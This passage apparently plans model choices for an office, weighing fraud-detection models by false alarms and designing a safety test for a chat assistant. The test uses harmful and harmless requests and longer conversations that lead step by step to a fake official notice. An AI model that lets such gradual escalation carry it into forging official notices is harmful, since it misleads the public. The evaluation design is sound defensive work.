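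Outcome A, with a lead of 8 points, would justify a shared model, provided it doesn't flag more honest applicants. If 10,000 messages arrive each month and 2% are fraudulent, every extra percentage point of false alarms delays 98 honest people. If the hardened XLM-R base then does as well as XLM-R large, the advantage comes from something other than a larger model body, and the office can choose the base model, which is cheaper. Outcome B, with a lead of about 1 point, would justify keeping the small dedicated model and spending the money on more labelled messages and regular new attacks.

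The office needs to decide on the assistant separately, because a dedicated model trained on 100 MB of text can't hold a useful conversation. It would compare a smaller and a larger chat model from the same family, both behind the same guard. The test could use 400 harmful requests in the office's own language, 400 matching harmless requests and a set of longer conversations that lead step by step to a fake notice. The larger model is worth its price if it gives clearly fewer harmful answers with the guard on and refuses no more of the harmless requests. If the two perform equally well, the office should take the smaller one and spend the savings on safety training. If both write the fake notice in the longer conversations, the office should not let either of them draft anything that looks like an official notice.
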